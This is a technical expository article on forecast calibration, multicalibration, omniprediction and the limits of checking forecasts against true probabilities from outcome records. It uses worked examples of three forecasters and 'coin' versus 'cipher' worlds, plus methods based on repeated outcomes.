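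A developer with many users could also avoid training a loss predictor for each one. Gollakota and colleagues show that one suitably multicalibrated predictor can estimate its own loss nearly as well as the best loss predictor in a class, for every proper loss that doesn't change too sharply with the forecast. A finite set of tests covers these infinitely many losses closely enough. Their algorithm needs a weak agnostic learner for the class of loss predictors.

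### Letting a predictor abstain

A self-estimate can determine when a predictor should decline to answer. In *selective prediction*, the predictor answers only the cases it is most confident about and passes the others to a person or a stronger model. The share of cases it answers is its *coverage*.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such systems with an ideal one that answers every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, the ideal system would make no mistakes when answering 80% of cases and would be right 88.9% of the time when answering 90%. Real systems fall short because some outcomes are unpredictable, the classifier is imperfect, and it ranks cases in the wrong order. Limited data, poor optimization and changes in the population can widen the measured gap.

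Ordinary recalibration mostly keeps cases in the same order of confidence. Relabelling forecaster 3's 95% as 80% and its 5% as 20% makes the self-estimate correct, but a system that answers the most confident cases first would still answer them in the same order. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments with images in 100 categories, temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate neural networks, improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. (Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two categories.) Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changes which cases rank highest.

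Multicalibration can do more than recalibration because it also corrects forecasts differently for different cases. Suppose a predictor answers "yes" when its forecast $p$ is at least 50% and "no" otherwise. Its forecast then implies that its chance of being right is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. For any rule that selects cases to answer, the number of right answers minus the number its forecasts imply is a weighted sum of $y - p$, with weights of 1 for selected "yes" answers, −1 for selected "no" answers and 0 elsewhere.

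Suppose the predictor passes against all these weights for a class of selection rules that includes choosing the most confident cases. By the predictor's self-estimates, the most confident cases have at least as high a share of right answers as any other selection of the same size. Replacing self-estimates with real outcomes changes each selection's number of right answers, divided by the population size, by at most $\varepsilon$. At coverage $c$, no rule in the class can beat choosing the most confident cases by more than $2\varepsilon/c$ in the share of right answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and coverage of 50%, that is 4 percentage points.

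Rabanser and Papernot draw a stronger conclusion from Gollakota and colleagues' theorem. They argue that if no loss predictor in a class has much of a gain, the system's ranking is close to ideal at every coverage. This is true only if the class is rich enough to identify the cases that the ideal ranking would put first. Suppose a predictor says 70% for every case, while the event is certain in half of them and has a 40% chance in the others. If no loss predictor in the class can tell the halves apart, none has a gain. But a system with the ideal ranking would always be right at 50% coverage, while this one is right 70% of the time. (Their proof also drops the division by coverage, which matters most when a system answers few cases.)

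They also trained small networks to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal encoding of each image. On the 100-category dataset and on photographs of 196 kinds of car, the gain grew substantially as an ordinary classifier trained, with or without temperature scaling, but it hardly changed for the averaged networks. Rabanser and Papernot take this as a sign that the averaged networks rank cases almost ideally. However, they report only how much the gain changed after the first round of training, so the gain for the averaged networks could also have been large from the start.

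### Acting on forecasts as if they were true

Most users of a forecast care more about the losses from their own decisions than about squared loss. The umbrella example in the first section showed that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts gets the average loss that the forecasts imply. Gopalan and colleagues, in their work on efficient calibration for decision making, call this benefit of calibration "no surprises". They call a second benefit "no regrets", meaning that a user who has only the forecast can do no better on average than by treating it as true.

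The event happens in a share $v$ of the cases given a calibrated forecast of $v$, so the best single action for those cases is the best action for a probability of $v$. Gopalan and Hu explain that the converse also holds. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if acting on its forecasts as if they were true is the best way to use them for every possible decision.

A user who trusts uncalibrated forecasts can lose money. Suppose a user of forecaster 3 may bet on either outcome of each case, winning $0.06 if right and losing $0.94 if wrong. At a forecast of 95%, a bet on the event appears to gain $0.01 on average. But the event happens in only 80% of these cases, so the bet loses $0.14 on average. Bets against the event at a forecast of 5% lose just as much, so the best a user can do with forecaster 3's forecasts is never to bet.

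*Calibration decision loss*, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the largest average cost of this kind over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For forecaster 3 it is 0.15. The average cost of the bet above approaches this value as the winnings shrink towards $0.05 and the possible loss grows towards $0.95.

Calibration decision loss is never more than twice the expected calibration error and never less than its square. Gopalan and Hu give an example near each end of this range. If a predictor always forecasts 50% and the event happens 55% of the time, the expected calibration error is 0.05, and someone who bets at even odds on the wrong side can do 0.10 worse than someone who bets on the right side. If the forecasts are instead spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is 5 points too high, the expected calibration error is again 0.05, but the calibration decision loss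 is below 0.003. For a choice between two actions, only forecasts just above the point where the best action changes lead to mistakes, and each mistake causes only a small loss.

An auditor can't estimate the full calibration decision loss from any fixed number of cases, because it covers every possible relabelling of the forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues found that allowing only relabellings that change gradually with the forecast doesn't help, even though the same restriction makes smooth calibration error easy to estimate. Allowing only order-preserving relabellings, as in the section on finite records, makes estimation possible. *Isotonic regression* is a standard recalibration method for finding the best relabelling of this kind, and a single relabelling from it does nearly as well as the best order-preserving relabelling for each proper loss.

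### One predictor for many losses

"No regrets" compares only different uses of the same forecasts. Forecaster 1 is calibrated and has a calibration decision loss of zero, but someone who knows what kind of case it is can do much better than someone who knows only forecaster 1's 50% forecast.

*Omniprediction* is a stronger guarantee. It is defined for a collection of losses and a class of rival rules, which choose actions directly from the case's description. A predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the collection, acting on its forecasts as if they were true gives an expected loss at most $\varepsilon$ higher than that of the best rule in the class. The best rule may differ for each loss, and developers would normally have to train a new model to find each one. An omnipredictor lets them train once, before they know the users' losses.

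The true probabilities would meet this standard for any losses and rules. The original 2022 proof that a learned predictor could do so relied on multicalibration and covered convex losses that don't change too sharply with the action. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more direct argument. If outcomes were drawn from the predictor's own probabilities, acting on its forecasts would be at least as good as following any rival rule. So it is enough that the comparison with each rule comes out nearly the same on real outcomes as on these simulated ones.

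They call this requirement *loss outcome indistinguishability*. Let $c(x)$ be the action that a rival rule chooses and let $k(p)$ be the best action if the probability is $p$. The quantity to compare is

$$u(x,y) = \ell\big(y, c(x)\big) - \ell\big(y, k(p(x))\big),$$

the extra cost of following the rule. Its average on simulated outcomes is never negative. If its averages on real and simulated outcomes differ by at most $\alpha$, for every loss and every rule, the predictor is an omnipredictor with error at most $\alpha$.

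Suppose the event costs 1 and insurance against it costs 0.3, so it is worth insuring any case with a probability above 30%:

| Forecaster | Policy | Average cost, real outcomes | Average cost, simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act on the forecasts (insure every case) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Insure kind A only | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Act on the forecasts (insure kind A only) | 0.25 | 0.175 |
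| 3 | Insure every case | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With forecaster 1's simulated outcomes, insuring only kind A costs 0.10 more than insuring every case, but with real outcomes it costs 0.05 less, so the user would have done better by following this rule. The difference of 0.15 shows that forecaster 1 fails the test for this loss and this rule.

The test has two parts. *Decision outcome indistinguishability* requires that acting on the forecasts produces about the same loss on real and simulated outcomes, which checks the self-estimate. *Hypothesis outcome indistinguishability* requires the same when acting on each rival rule instead. In both parts, the weight on $y - p$ is the difference between an action's loss if the event happens and its loss if it doesn't. This difference depends only on the forecast in the first part, which makes the condition a form of calibration, and only on the case's description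 in the second, which makes it a form of multiaccuracy. Forecaster 1 passes the first part and fails the second.

Calibration and multiaccuracy together, called *calibrated multiaccuracy*, are therefore enough for loss outcome indistinguishability. The groups or weights for multiaccuracy have to match the losses and rules. If the rules only answer yes or no, multiaccuracy for those rules is enough for essentially any loss. For other rules, it is enough for the losses used in linear and logistic regression, but other losses need a richer set of weights. Noarov and Roth use the same approach to get omniprediction from their deterministic predictor. For the calibration part, they test whether the forecast is above some threshold.

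### Which of these guarantees require calibration

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the reverse implications don't hold. Omniprediction doesn't require calibration, multiaccuracy, or even that the average forecast match the average outcome.

The proof uses the fact that, for a proper loss, moving a forecast towards the true probability never increases the expected loss. Moving any of an omnipredictor's forecasts towards the true probabilities, without passing them, therefore leaves it an omnipredictor. This includes correcting only the forecasts that are too low, or only those that are too high.

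For example, suppose each case is a string of random bits and the event happens exactly when the number of 1s is odd. The rival rules may use only one bit, which gives no information about the event. A predictor that always forecasts 50% is then an omnipredictor for the losses in the 2022 result. A second predictor forecasts 100% when the event will happen and 50% otherwise. It is closer to the truth and is still an omnipredictor, but its average forecast is 75% for an event that happens half the time.

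If insurance cost 0.6, someone who used these forecasts would insure only the cases with a forecast of 100%. They would expect an average cost of 0.55, but the actual average would be 0.30.

Loss outcome indistinguishability rules out such surprises. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that it implies both of its parts under two mild conditions. The loss function must have a *neutral action*, for which the loss is the same whether or not the event happens, and the rival rules must include always choosing the same action. If the predictor meets the combined requirement with error $\alpha$, it meets the decision part with error $\alpha$ and the hypothesis part with error $2\alpha$.

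Insurance is a neutral action in the example above, so insuring every case costs 0.30 on both real and simulated outcomes. If the comparison with this policy differs between real and simulated outcomes, the difference must come from the cost of acting on the forecasts. Acting on forecaster 3's forecasts costs 0.05 less than insuring every case on real outcomes, and 0.125 less on simulated ones. The gap of 0.075 is the error in forecaster 3's self-estimate. For this loss, forecaster 3 still leads to the best action for both kinds of case, so no rule that uses the kind does better.

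For squared loss, the neutral action is to announce 50%. Casacuberta and colleagues show that if a loss has no neutral action, adding a term that depends only on the outcome can create one without changing anyone's best action.

More predictors qualify as omnipredictors than satisfy loss outcome indistinguishability, so developers who need only good decisions may be aiming for a stricter guarantee than they need. But a user who has to budget for losses in advance, or who wants to know when to ask for a second opinion, also needs the predictor's estimate of its own loss to be accurate. The calibration this requires can be weaker than a small expected calibration error, and Casacuberta and colleagues note that, for proper losses, developers can achieve it without the extra data needed for the stricter measure.

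### Knowing the loss but not its cause

A predictor can estimate its own loss correctly even if its forecasts are far from the true probabilities. Forecaster 2's forecasts may all equal the true probabilities, or they may all be wrong because every true probability is 0 or 1. Its self-estimate of 0.16 is correct in both cases. Using $p(1-p)$ as the self-estimate assumes that all the loss comes from chance, but the test checks only the total loss.

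Loss predictors have the same limitation. Developers sometimes use them to choose which new cases to collect and label, on the theory that a model has most to learn where its loss is high. But a high loss may come from outcomes that nobody could predict from the description, and labelling more of those cases would waste effort. A predicted loss that reliably differs from the self-estimate is a better signal, because it implies an error in the forecasts. If the two agree, the forecasts may still be far from the true probabilities in ways that the loss predictor can't detect.

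## What outcomes alone cannot show

Forecaster 2 from the running example gives every kind A case a probability of 80% and every kind B case 20%, and the event happens at exactly those rates. It passes every test that uses the kind, estimates its own loss correctly, and has a squared loss of 0.16. All of this could be true in two very different worlds.

In the *coin world*, every case is like the toss of a weighted coin, with a true probability of 0.8 for each A case and 0.2 for each B case. The forecasts equal the true probabilities, so the average of $(p - p^*)^2$ is 0.

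In the *cipher world*, a cipher with a secret key turns each case's description into a number from 1 to 10. The event happens in an A case if the number is 8 or less, and in a B case if it is 2 or less. Chance plays no part, so every true probability is 0 or 1. Forecaster 2 is off by 0.2 in four fifths of the cases and by 0.8 in the other fifth, so the average of $(p - p^*)^2$ is 0.16.

### Why the two records look the same

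We could replace the cipher with a table that lists a random number from 1 to 10 for every possible description. If no description occurs twice, each outcome depends on a new entry. The outcomes then have exactly the same distribution as in the coin world, because it doesn't matter whether someone drew the entry long ago or draws it when the event is due.

A good cipher is a *pseudorandom function*, which means that no efficient program can distinguish its output from a table of random coin flips without the key. A tester that could distinguish outcomes generated by the cipher from outcomes generated by coin flips could also break the cipher. Cryptographers believe that such ciphers exist, and Dwork and colleagues use pseudorandom functions as an example of true probabilities that no efficient predictor can approximate.

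This limit applies to every feasible calculation on a record of cases, forecasts and outcomes, including calibration tables, bets, loss predictors and methods nobody has invented yet. If an estimate of inaccuracy is nearly always close to 0 in the coin world, it is also nearly always close to 0 in the cipher world, where the true inaccuracy is 0.16. An auditor who always reported the midpoint, 0.08, would be wrong by 0.08 in both worlds.

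The argument holds only if no case repeats. If the same case could run twice, the two outcomes would always agree in the cipher world but only 68% of the time in the coin world.

Doctors have good reasons to think that similar patients usually have similar chances, and anyone who accepts this can dismiss the cipher world as far-fetched. But those reasons come from biology and past experience with medicine, not from the record of forecasts and outcomes. Patterns much simpler than a cipher can also escape the testers that auditors actually use. As Gopalan and Hu put it, a large loss may mean that nature is random, or that it is deterministic but too complex for the models at hand to distinguish from randomness.

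### A floor and a ceiling

Outcomes do put an upper limit on the inaccuracy. The squared loss is the inaccuracy plus a part due to chance. That part can't be negative, so the inaccuracy is never more than the squared loss.

Any distinguisher that succeeds gives a floor. Its advantage is $a = \mathbb{E}[w(p^* - p)]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that

$$a^2 \le \mathbb{E}\big[w^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(p^* - p)^2\big].$$

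Dividing by the average of $w^2$ and adding the ceiling gives

$$\frac{a^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(p - p^*)^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(y - p)^2\big].$$

For the three forecasters, the best distinguisher that uses only the kind and the outcome gives these limits:

| Forecaster | Advantage | Floor on inaccuracy | Ceiling on inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always 50%) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
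| 2 (80% and 20%) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 3 (95% and 5%) | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 |

The gap between floor and ceiling is 0.16 in every row. The floor measures how far the forecasts are from the event rate for each kind. The remaining 0.16 could be chance, hidden error or any mixture of the two. For example, the true probability might be 100% for half of the A cases and 60% for the other half, and 0% for half of the B cases and 40% for the other half. Forecaster 2's inaccuracy would then be 0.04, and chance would account for the other 0.12.

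Dividing by the average of $w^2$ matters for small groups. In the earlier example, where forecasts are 0.3 too high for 2% of the population, the advantage is only 0.006, and its square is 0.000036. Dividing by the average of $w^2$, which is 0.02, gives a floor of 0.0018, exactly what those errors contribute to the inaccuracy. An auditor with a finite record should also allow for noise in the measured advantage. If the measured advantage is 0.30 but the true value could be as low as 0.25, the floor for forecaster 1 drops from 0.09 to 0.0625.

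The ceiling is most informative when outcomes are easy to predict. If a predictor has an expected squared loss of 0.01, its root-mean-square error relative to the true probabilities is at most 0.1, in the cipher world or any other. Outcomes alone can show that forecasts are close to the true probabilities only when outcomes are easy to predict.

The average squared loss puts a ceiling on the mean squared error between the forecasts and the true probabilities, but this ceiling is of little use for rare events. If an event happens in 1 case in 1,000, a forecaster who always says 0% has an average squared loss of only 0.001. That still allows a root-mean-square error of about 0.03, some thirty times the event's overall rate.

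### Cases that share a forecast

Calibration tables do not show grouping loss. For squared loss, this is the variance of the true probability among cases that share a forecast, averaged over the forecasts. Forecaster 2 is calibrated, so all of its inaccuracy is grouping loss, which is 0 in the coin world and 0.16 in the cipher world.

A calibrated predictor can get a high share of yes-or-no answers right and still give the wrong probabilities for individual cases. Suppose it says 70% for a set of cases, half with a true probability of 55% and half with 85%. "Yes" is the best answer in every case, so its yes-or-no answers are as good as possible, but each probability is off by 15 percentage points. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a similar counterexample and show how to measure part of this error.

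They split the cases that share a forecast into regions according to their descriptions. If the forecast is 0.7 and the event happens in 60% of one half and 80% of the other, the true probabilities must vary. The general rule is

$$\text{grouping loss} = \text{variance between regions} + \text{average variance within regions}.$$

An auditor can estimate the variance between regions from outcomes. Here it is 0.01, which is a lower bound on the grouping loss for that forecast. The auditor cannot estimate the variance within regions, though splitting the regions further may reveal some of it.

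Two effects can make the estimate too high. If each region contains only ten cases, the event rates will differ by chance. Those differences alone would produce an estimated grouping loss of about 0.02, even if a forecast of 0.7 were correct for every case. Binning can also inflate the estimate. Suppose a predictor's forecasts are all correct and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Putting them in a single bin and treating them all as forecasts of 0.75 creates a grouping loss of about 0.02 that the original predictor didn't have. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for both effects.

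In 2022 they reported the first evidence of grouping loss in pre-trained image and language models, particularly when the test cases came from a different population than the training cases. Rabanser and Papernot later found that recalibration hardly improved image classifiers' selection of which cases to answer. This is consistent with the 2022 result, but it doesn't measure how large the grouping loss is in current models.

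A measured lower bound of zero on grouping loss is much weaker evidence of accuracy than a positive bound is of error. In the cipher world, forecaster 2's measured grouping loss would be close to zero under every feasible way of splitting the cases.

### Why more data doesn't help

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that without assumptions about the true probabilities, no method can use a long record to report, for example, that a new patient's true probability is between 0.75 and 0.85, with 90% confidence. An auditor who gives up on measuring the exact error therefore needs such assumptions even to get a range like this.

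A method takes the records of $n$ independent cases, including their outcomes, and a new case $x$ from the same population. It returns an interval for the new case's true probability, $p^*(x)$. For 90% confidence, the interval must contain $p^*(x)$ at least 90% of the time, averaged over records and new cases. This requirement is fairly weak, because the method can do badly on some kinds of patient if it does well enough on others. But the method must meet it for every possible population.

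Barber's theorem applies to populations in which every individual description has probability zero, so cases practically never repeat. In every such population, the intervals from a method that meets the requirement must also contain the *outcome*, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

The reason is that the method's interval has the same distribution in the coin world as it would if the table of random numbers had settled every outcome in advance. With the table, the new case's true probability would be 0 or 1, and the interval would still have to cover it. The interval therefore has to cover 0 or 1 just as often in the coin world, where the true probability is 0.8 or 0.2.

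Barber also calculated how long the intervals must be. If every case has the same true probability, the limits for 90% confidence are:

| True probability of every case | Smallest possible average length |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.05 |

The limit doesn't depend on the number of cases $n$, so once it applies, a billion cases are no better than a thousand. The limit is also 0.75 in the coin world, which mixes 0.2 and 0.8. When every true probability is 0.5, a method that uses no data can reach the limit of 0.90 by giving the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise.

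Barber constructs a method that approaches these limits as the record grows, if some algorithm can learn the population's true probabilities. The intervals therefore stay wide even when the forecasts converge on those probabilities. The method can't give narrower intervals for a simple population because its guarantee must also hold for complicated ones.

Computing power doesn't help either. Someone with unlimited time could break the cipher by trying every key, but a table of unrelated random numbers has no key. The only way to learn an entry is to see the outcome of that case.

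Any real description has finitely many possible values, so Barber's condition never holds exactly. But when possible descriptions vastly outnumber cases, as with genomes, repeats are so rare that the same reasoning applies almost unchanged.

Precise intervals are possible for easier targets, such as the average true probability in a fixed group, which an auditor can estimate as closely as the number of cases allows. Barber suggests a smoothed version of $p^*$ as another target. One can also get narrow intervals for $p^*$ itself by assuming that it changes slowly as the description changes. Similar cases then serve as approximate repeats, but the intervals can be trusted only as much as the assumption.

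### Comparing forecasts with the true probabilities

A stricter test than outcome indistinguishability would compare the forecasts with the true probabilities. Dwork and colleagues call this *prediction indistinguishability*. The distinguisher receives a case, its real outcome, and either the true probability or the forecast. The predictor passes if no distinguisher in the class behaves differently depending on which of the two it receives.

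Even a very simple distinguisher is extremely powerful when it is given the outcome together with either the true probability or the forecast. It computes the distance between the outcome and the number it is given, and outputs 0 with a probability equal to that distance and 1 otherwise. In the cipher world, the true probability always equals the outcome, so the distinguisher always outputs 1 when given true probabilities. With forecaster 2's forecasts, the distance averages 0.32, so it outputs 1 only 68% of the time. Its advantage is therefore 0.32, which is exactly the average size of forecaster 2's errors. In the coin world, the forecasts equal the true probabilities, so the advantage is zero.

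The proof that passing this test implies small errors requires true probabilities close to 0 or 1. If they are all 0.5, the distance averages 0.5 whatever the forecasts are, and the distinguisher has no advantage against anyone. Squaring the distance removes this restriction. A distinguisher that answers 1 with probability $(y - \text{number})^2$ has an advantage of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-p^*)^2\big],$$

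which is the inaccuracy itself. A predictor can therefore pass at tolerance $\varepsilon$ only if its inaccuracy is at most $\varepsilon$. Requiring prediction indistinguishability amounts to requiring accuracy, and nobody can run the test without already having the true probabilities.

An exception is a test that forecasts nearly always pass when they are correct, such as a calibration test on a long record. Suppose correct forecasts fail the test with probability at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the true probabilities are. The true probabilities then nearly always pass on real outcomes. The predictor's forecasts nearly always pass on outcomes simulated from those forecasts, because the forecasts are correct for those outcomes. Both comparisons therefore depend almost entirely on how often the forecasts pass on real outcomes. Dwork and colleagues prove that the two kinds of indistinguishability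 are equivalent for such tests, up to a factor of three in the tolerance, so giving the tester the true probabilities would hardly help.

### Missing facts and missing computation

A forecast can be 80% rather than 100% for several reasons, and whether it counts as accurate can depend on the reason. Suppose the outcomes in the running example depend on a gene that isn't in the patients' files, and 80% of patients with the same file have the favourable version. The true probability given the file is then 0.8, and forecaster 2 is perfectly accurate, even though the gene already determines each patient's outcome.

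Now suppose the file contains the whole genome, which determines the outcome through chemistry that nobody can simulate. The true probability given the file is then 0 or 1, and forecaster 2's inaccuracy is 0.16.

| What settles the outcome | Inaccuracy of forecaster 2 | What could reduce its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance at the time of the event | 0 | Nothing |
| A fact missing from the description | 0 | Collecting that fact |
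| A rule applied to the description that nobody can compute | 0.16 | A better algorithm, more computing power or a helpful measurement |
| A separate, unrelated answer for each description | 0.16 | Seeing the outcome for the same description |

The squared loss is 0.16 in every row, so an inaccuracy of zero is no reason to stop looking for better forecasts, and an inaccuracy of 0.16 may be impossible to reduce in practice.

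A measurement can also replace a computation. Dwork and colleagues note that a person may easily obtain a richer description even when no efficient algorithm could derive the new information from the old description. For instance, a cheap blood test might reveal the result of chemistry that nobody can simulate. Adding the test result would make the true probabilities easy to compute. It wouldn't change them, as adding a missing gene would, because the genome already determined them.

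### Is there a true probability to miss?

All of this treats $p^*$ as if it were a fact about each case, which many people who have thought about probability doubt. The logician John Venn raised the reference class problem, described in the first section, as early as 1866. Richard von Mises, who built a theory of probability on long-run frequencies, called it "total nonsense" to name any one value as an individual's risk. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, quotes both and argues that medicine has ignored the problem.

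Stern's main evidence is a 1995 study of two models that predict death in intensive care. They were similarly well calibrated and about equally good at separating patients who died from those who survived. Across 11,320 patients, their average forecasts differed by only one percentage point. But their forecasts for the same patient differed by more than 20 points in 19.8% of cases and by 10 to 20 points in another 19.1%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common.

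Stern also gives an example with six patients, three of whom have the event. There are nine ways to split them into a high-risk half with two events and a low-risk half with one. All nine are equally well calibrated and equally good at separating the patients, yet no patient is in the same half every time. Stern concludes that individuals have no unique risk, and that a model sorts a population by risk without determining any individual's risk.

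The disagreement doesn't quite prove this. Each intensive care model could be exactly right given its own risk factors, and there would also be a true probability given all the factors together. In the miniature example, someone who had all nine splits would notice that the patients with the event are in the high-risk half six times out of nine, while the other patients are there only three times. The splits together contain information that no single split contains. But Stern is right that "the patient's risk" means little until someone says what information it is based on.

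Dawid shows how hard it is to choose which information to base a probability on. Suppose Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. To estimate his risk of failing, a forecaster could use Karl's failure rate on other exams or other students' failure rate on the statistics exam. Both are reasonable, and they usually differ. The forecaster could keep adding background information until the estimate settled at a "deep" risk, but Dawid sees little reason to expect that it would.

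Dawid then tries the opposite approach, starting from individual forecasts and asking how group frequencies constrain them. For a given body of information, he calls a sequence of forecasts *valid* if it uses only that information and is calibrated on every subset of cases that someone could select with it. The difference between any two valid sequences of forecasts tends to zero, so group frequencies nearly determine the individual probabilities, relative to the chosen information.

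This holds only in the limit. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of people does not affect validity, so validity never determines one person's risk. There is also no general method for computing valid forecasts. Still, the approach explains how a forecast of 80% can be right in a deterministic world. With more detailed information, the valid forecasts might be 0% or 100%, but they would average 80% over the cases where the forecast based on less information was 80%.

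Dawid defines usable information precisely using computability theory, which concerns whether a program could do a calculation at all, however long it took. By that standard, a program with the key built in could select the cases that forecaster 2 gets wrong in the cipher world. Forecaster 2 would be valid for someone who knew only the kind, but not for someone who had the full description. Outcome indistinguishability instead limits the testers to calculations they can perform in practice.

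Dawid regards a probability as the odds at which a well-informed person would bet. Others can check that person's record and, if it holds up, have some limited confidence in the next forecast. But Dawid refuses to judge forecasts as estimates of objective individual risks, since nobody knows those risks and "there are no such things". On this view, the hidden error in the cipher world is the forecaster's failure to extract everything that the description contains, not a distance from an objective risk. Dawid suggests that deliberately using less information can be sensible. Forecasts for parole decisions, for example, could use a few characteristics fixed by law, because such forecasts are easier to check than those based on a whole life history.

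Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, in which someone simplifies the description of a situation and then applies a model to it. This is true even of roulette, where the equal chances for every number come from ignoring the speed of the ball. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used the ball's speed to make better predictions.

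Höltgen considers probabilities useful when they add up to the right number of events in the sets of cases that matter to someone. Suppose each event in a kind A case pays $10 and each event in a kind B case pays $50. For the 1,000 cases in the running example, forecaster 2 predicts 400 A events and 100 B events, for a total of $9,000. The user receives that amount in both the coin world and the cipher world, so the prediction can succeed without a true probability behind any single forecast.

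If there is no true value, a forecast has no hidden error in the sense of a distance from it. The cipher's rule is just another prediction method, which nobody can run without the key. Höltgen accepts that sharper forecasts allow better decisions. To compare every possible combination of decisions, a user would need every forecast to be exactly 0 or 1 and correct.

The problem behind the two-worlds argument remains, and we can state it without $p^*$. In the cipher world, someone with the key could predict every outcome correctly and have a squared loss of 0, while forecaster 2's loss is 0.16. In the coin world, no method has an expected loss below 0.16. We can't tell from the record which world it came from.

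## Evidence that narrows the gap: repeated outcomes, rival predictors and new information

The coin world and the cipher world produce the same record because each case has only one outcome. If we can run the same cases twice, we can tell the two worlds apart with a short calculation, which also measures the predictor's inaccuracy directly.

### Two outcomes for the same case

Suppose each case $x$ has two outcomes, $y_1$ and $y_2$, drawn independently with probability $p^*(x)$. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so for any one case

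$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y_1)(p-y_2)\,\big|\,x\big] = (p-p^*)(p-p^*) = (p-p^*)^2.$$

Averaging $(p-y_1)(p-y_2)$ over all cases gives the inaccuracy, $\mathbb{E}[(p-p^*)^2]$, because the chance variation in $y_1$ is unrelated to that in $y_2$ and averages out. The squared loss multiplies $p-y$ by itself, so it also includes the square of the chance variation in $y$.

Here is the calculation for forecaster 2's kind A cases, which all have a forecast of 0.8:

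| The two outcomes | Product | Share of pairs, coin world | Share of pairs, cipher world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0.04 | 64% | 80% |
| One of each | −0.16 | 32% | 0% |
| Both 0 | 0.64 | 4% | 20% |
| Average product | | 0 | 0.16 |

Kind B gives the same averages. The pairs also measure how much of the squared loss comes from chance, which is half the share of pairs that disagree.

An auditor needs very few pairs to tell these two worlds apart. A single disagreement rules out the cipher world. In the coin world 68% of pairs agree, so the chance that eight pairs all agree is below 5%. This is an outcome indistinguishability test in which the distinguisher sees two outcomes per case instead of one. A distinguisher that outputs 1 when the outcomes agree has an advantage of 0.32 against forecaster 2 in the cipher world.

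Barber's theorem, which rules out narrow intervals for the true probability, assumes one outcome per case. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, show that narrow intervals are possible with two. Suppose a set of these outcome pairs establishes that the inaccuracy, the forecast's average squared error, is at most 0.0025. At most 10% of cases can then have an error above 0.16, since a larger share would push the average over 0.0025. The forecast plus or minus 0.16 therefore contains the true probability in at least 90% of cases, with no assumption about how $p^*$ behaves. Johnson and colleagues also let the width vary from case to case, using a model's estimate of its own error, corrected with held-out pairs. Like the coverage requirement in Barber's theorem, the guarantee is an average over cases.

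### What counts as a repeat

If the two outcomes aren't independent given the description, the formula gains a term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y_1)(p-y_2)\,\big|\,x\big] = (p-p^*)^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(y_1,y_2\,|\,x).$$

The covariance is positive if the outcomes tend to agree for some reason that isn't in the description. For example, if two annotators discuss an image before labelling it, a good predictor will look inaccurate. In the extreme case, someone copies one outcome into both columns, and the formula returns the ordinary squared loss. Similarly, *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained to predict pairs, but given only one real outcome per case, can estimate its total uncertainty but can't separate the part due to chance from the part due to what it hasn't learned.

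A proper repeat keeps everything in the description fixed and draws everything else again. In an example from the previous section, 80% of patients with the same file have the favourable version of a gene that the file doesn't mention. Two different patients with that file are a proper repeat, and the average product for a forecast of 80% is 0. If one patient could go through the illness twice, the gene would be the same both times, and the average product would be 0.16. That number would measure the forecast's distance from a different true probability, the one given both the file and the gene.

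Repeated outcomes are easy to get from a simulation, by keeping the inputs and changing the random seed, and from a language model, by sampling several answers to the same prompt with the same settings. Several people can also label the same image, but their labels are repeated outcomes only of what annotators say. If two doctors read the same X-ray, their answers help to test a forecast of how often doctors would recommend a cast, but both doctors could be wrong about the bone.

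Elections and patients' lives don't repeat, so an auditor would have to use similar cases and assume that they have similar probabilities.

### Predicting the second outcome from the first

The two-outcome formula gives an average over cases that already have two outcomes. Johnson and colleagues wanted a model to also estimate its own error on a new case. They trained it on pairs of answers to predict the first answer, then the second after seeing the first. They compare the second prediction to a student copying from a neighbour. An expert who already knows the right probabilities gains nothing by looking at someone else's answer, so a model that changes its forecast after seeing the first answer must not have fully known them.

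Let $p(1)$ be the forecast before looking and $p(1\,|\,1)$ the forecast for the second answer after seeing that the first was 1. The estimated squared error is

$$p(1)\,\big[p(1\,|\,1) - p(1)\big].$$

For a kind A case in the cipher world, the forecast rises from 0.8 to 1, so the estimate is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. In the coin world, the forecast stays at 0.8, so the estimate is 0. Johnson and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average whenever the model's forecasts of pairs are calibrated. This is ordinary calibration with pairs as the outcomes, so a record of pairs can test it.

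They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The networks had to predict what share of people would choose each of ten labels. In a harder version, they added more categories and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares two networks trained on pairs against a common alternative, which trains eight networks separately and uses the spread of their forecasts as the error estimate.

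| Method | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
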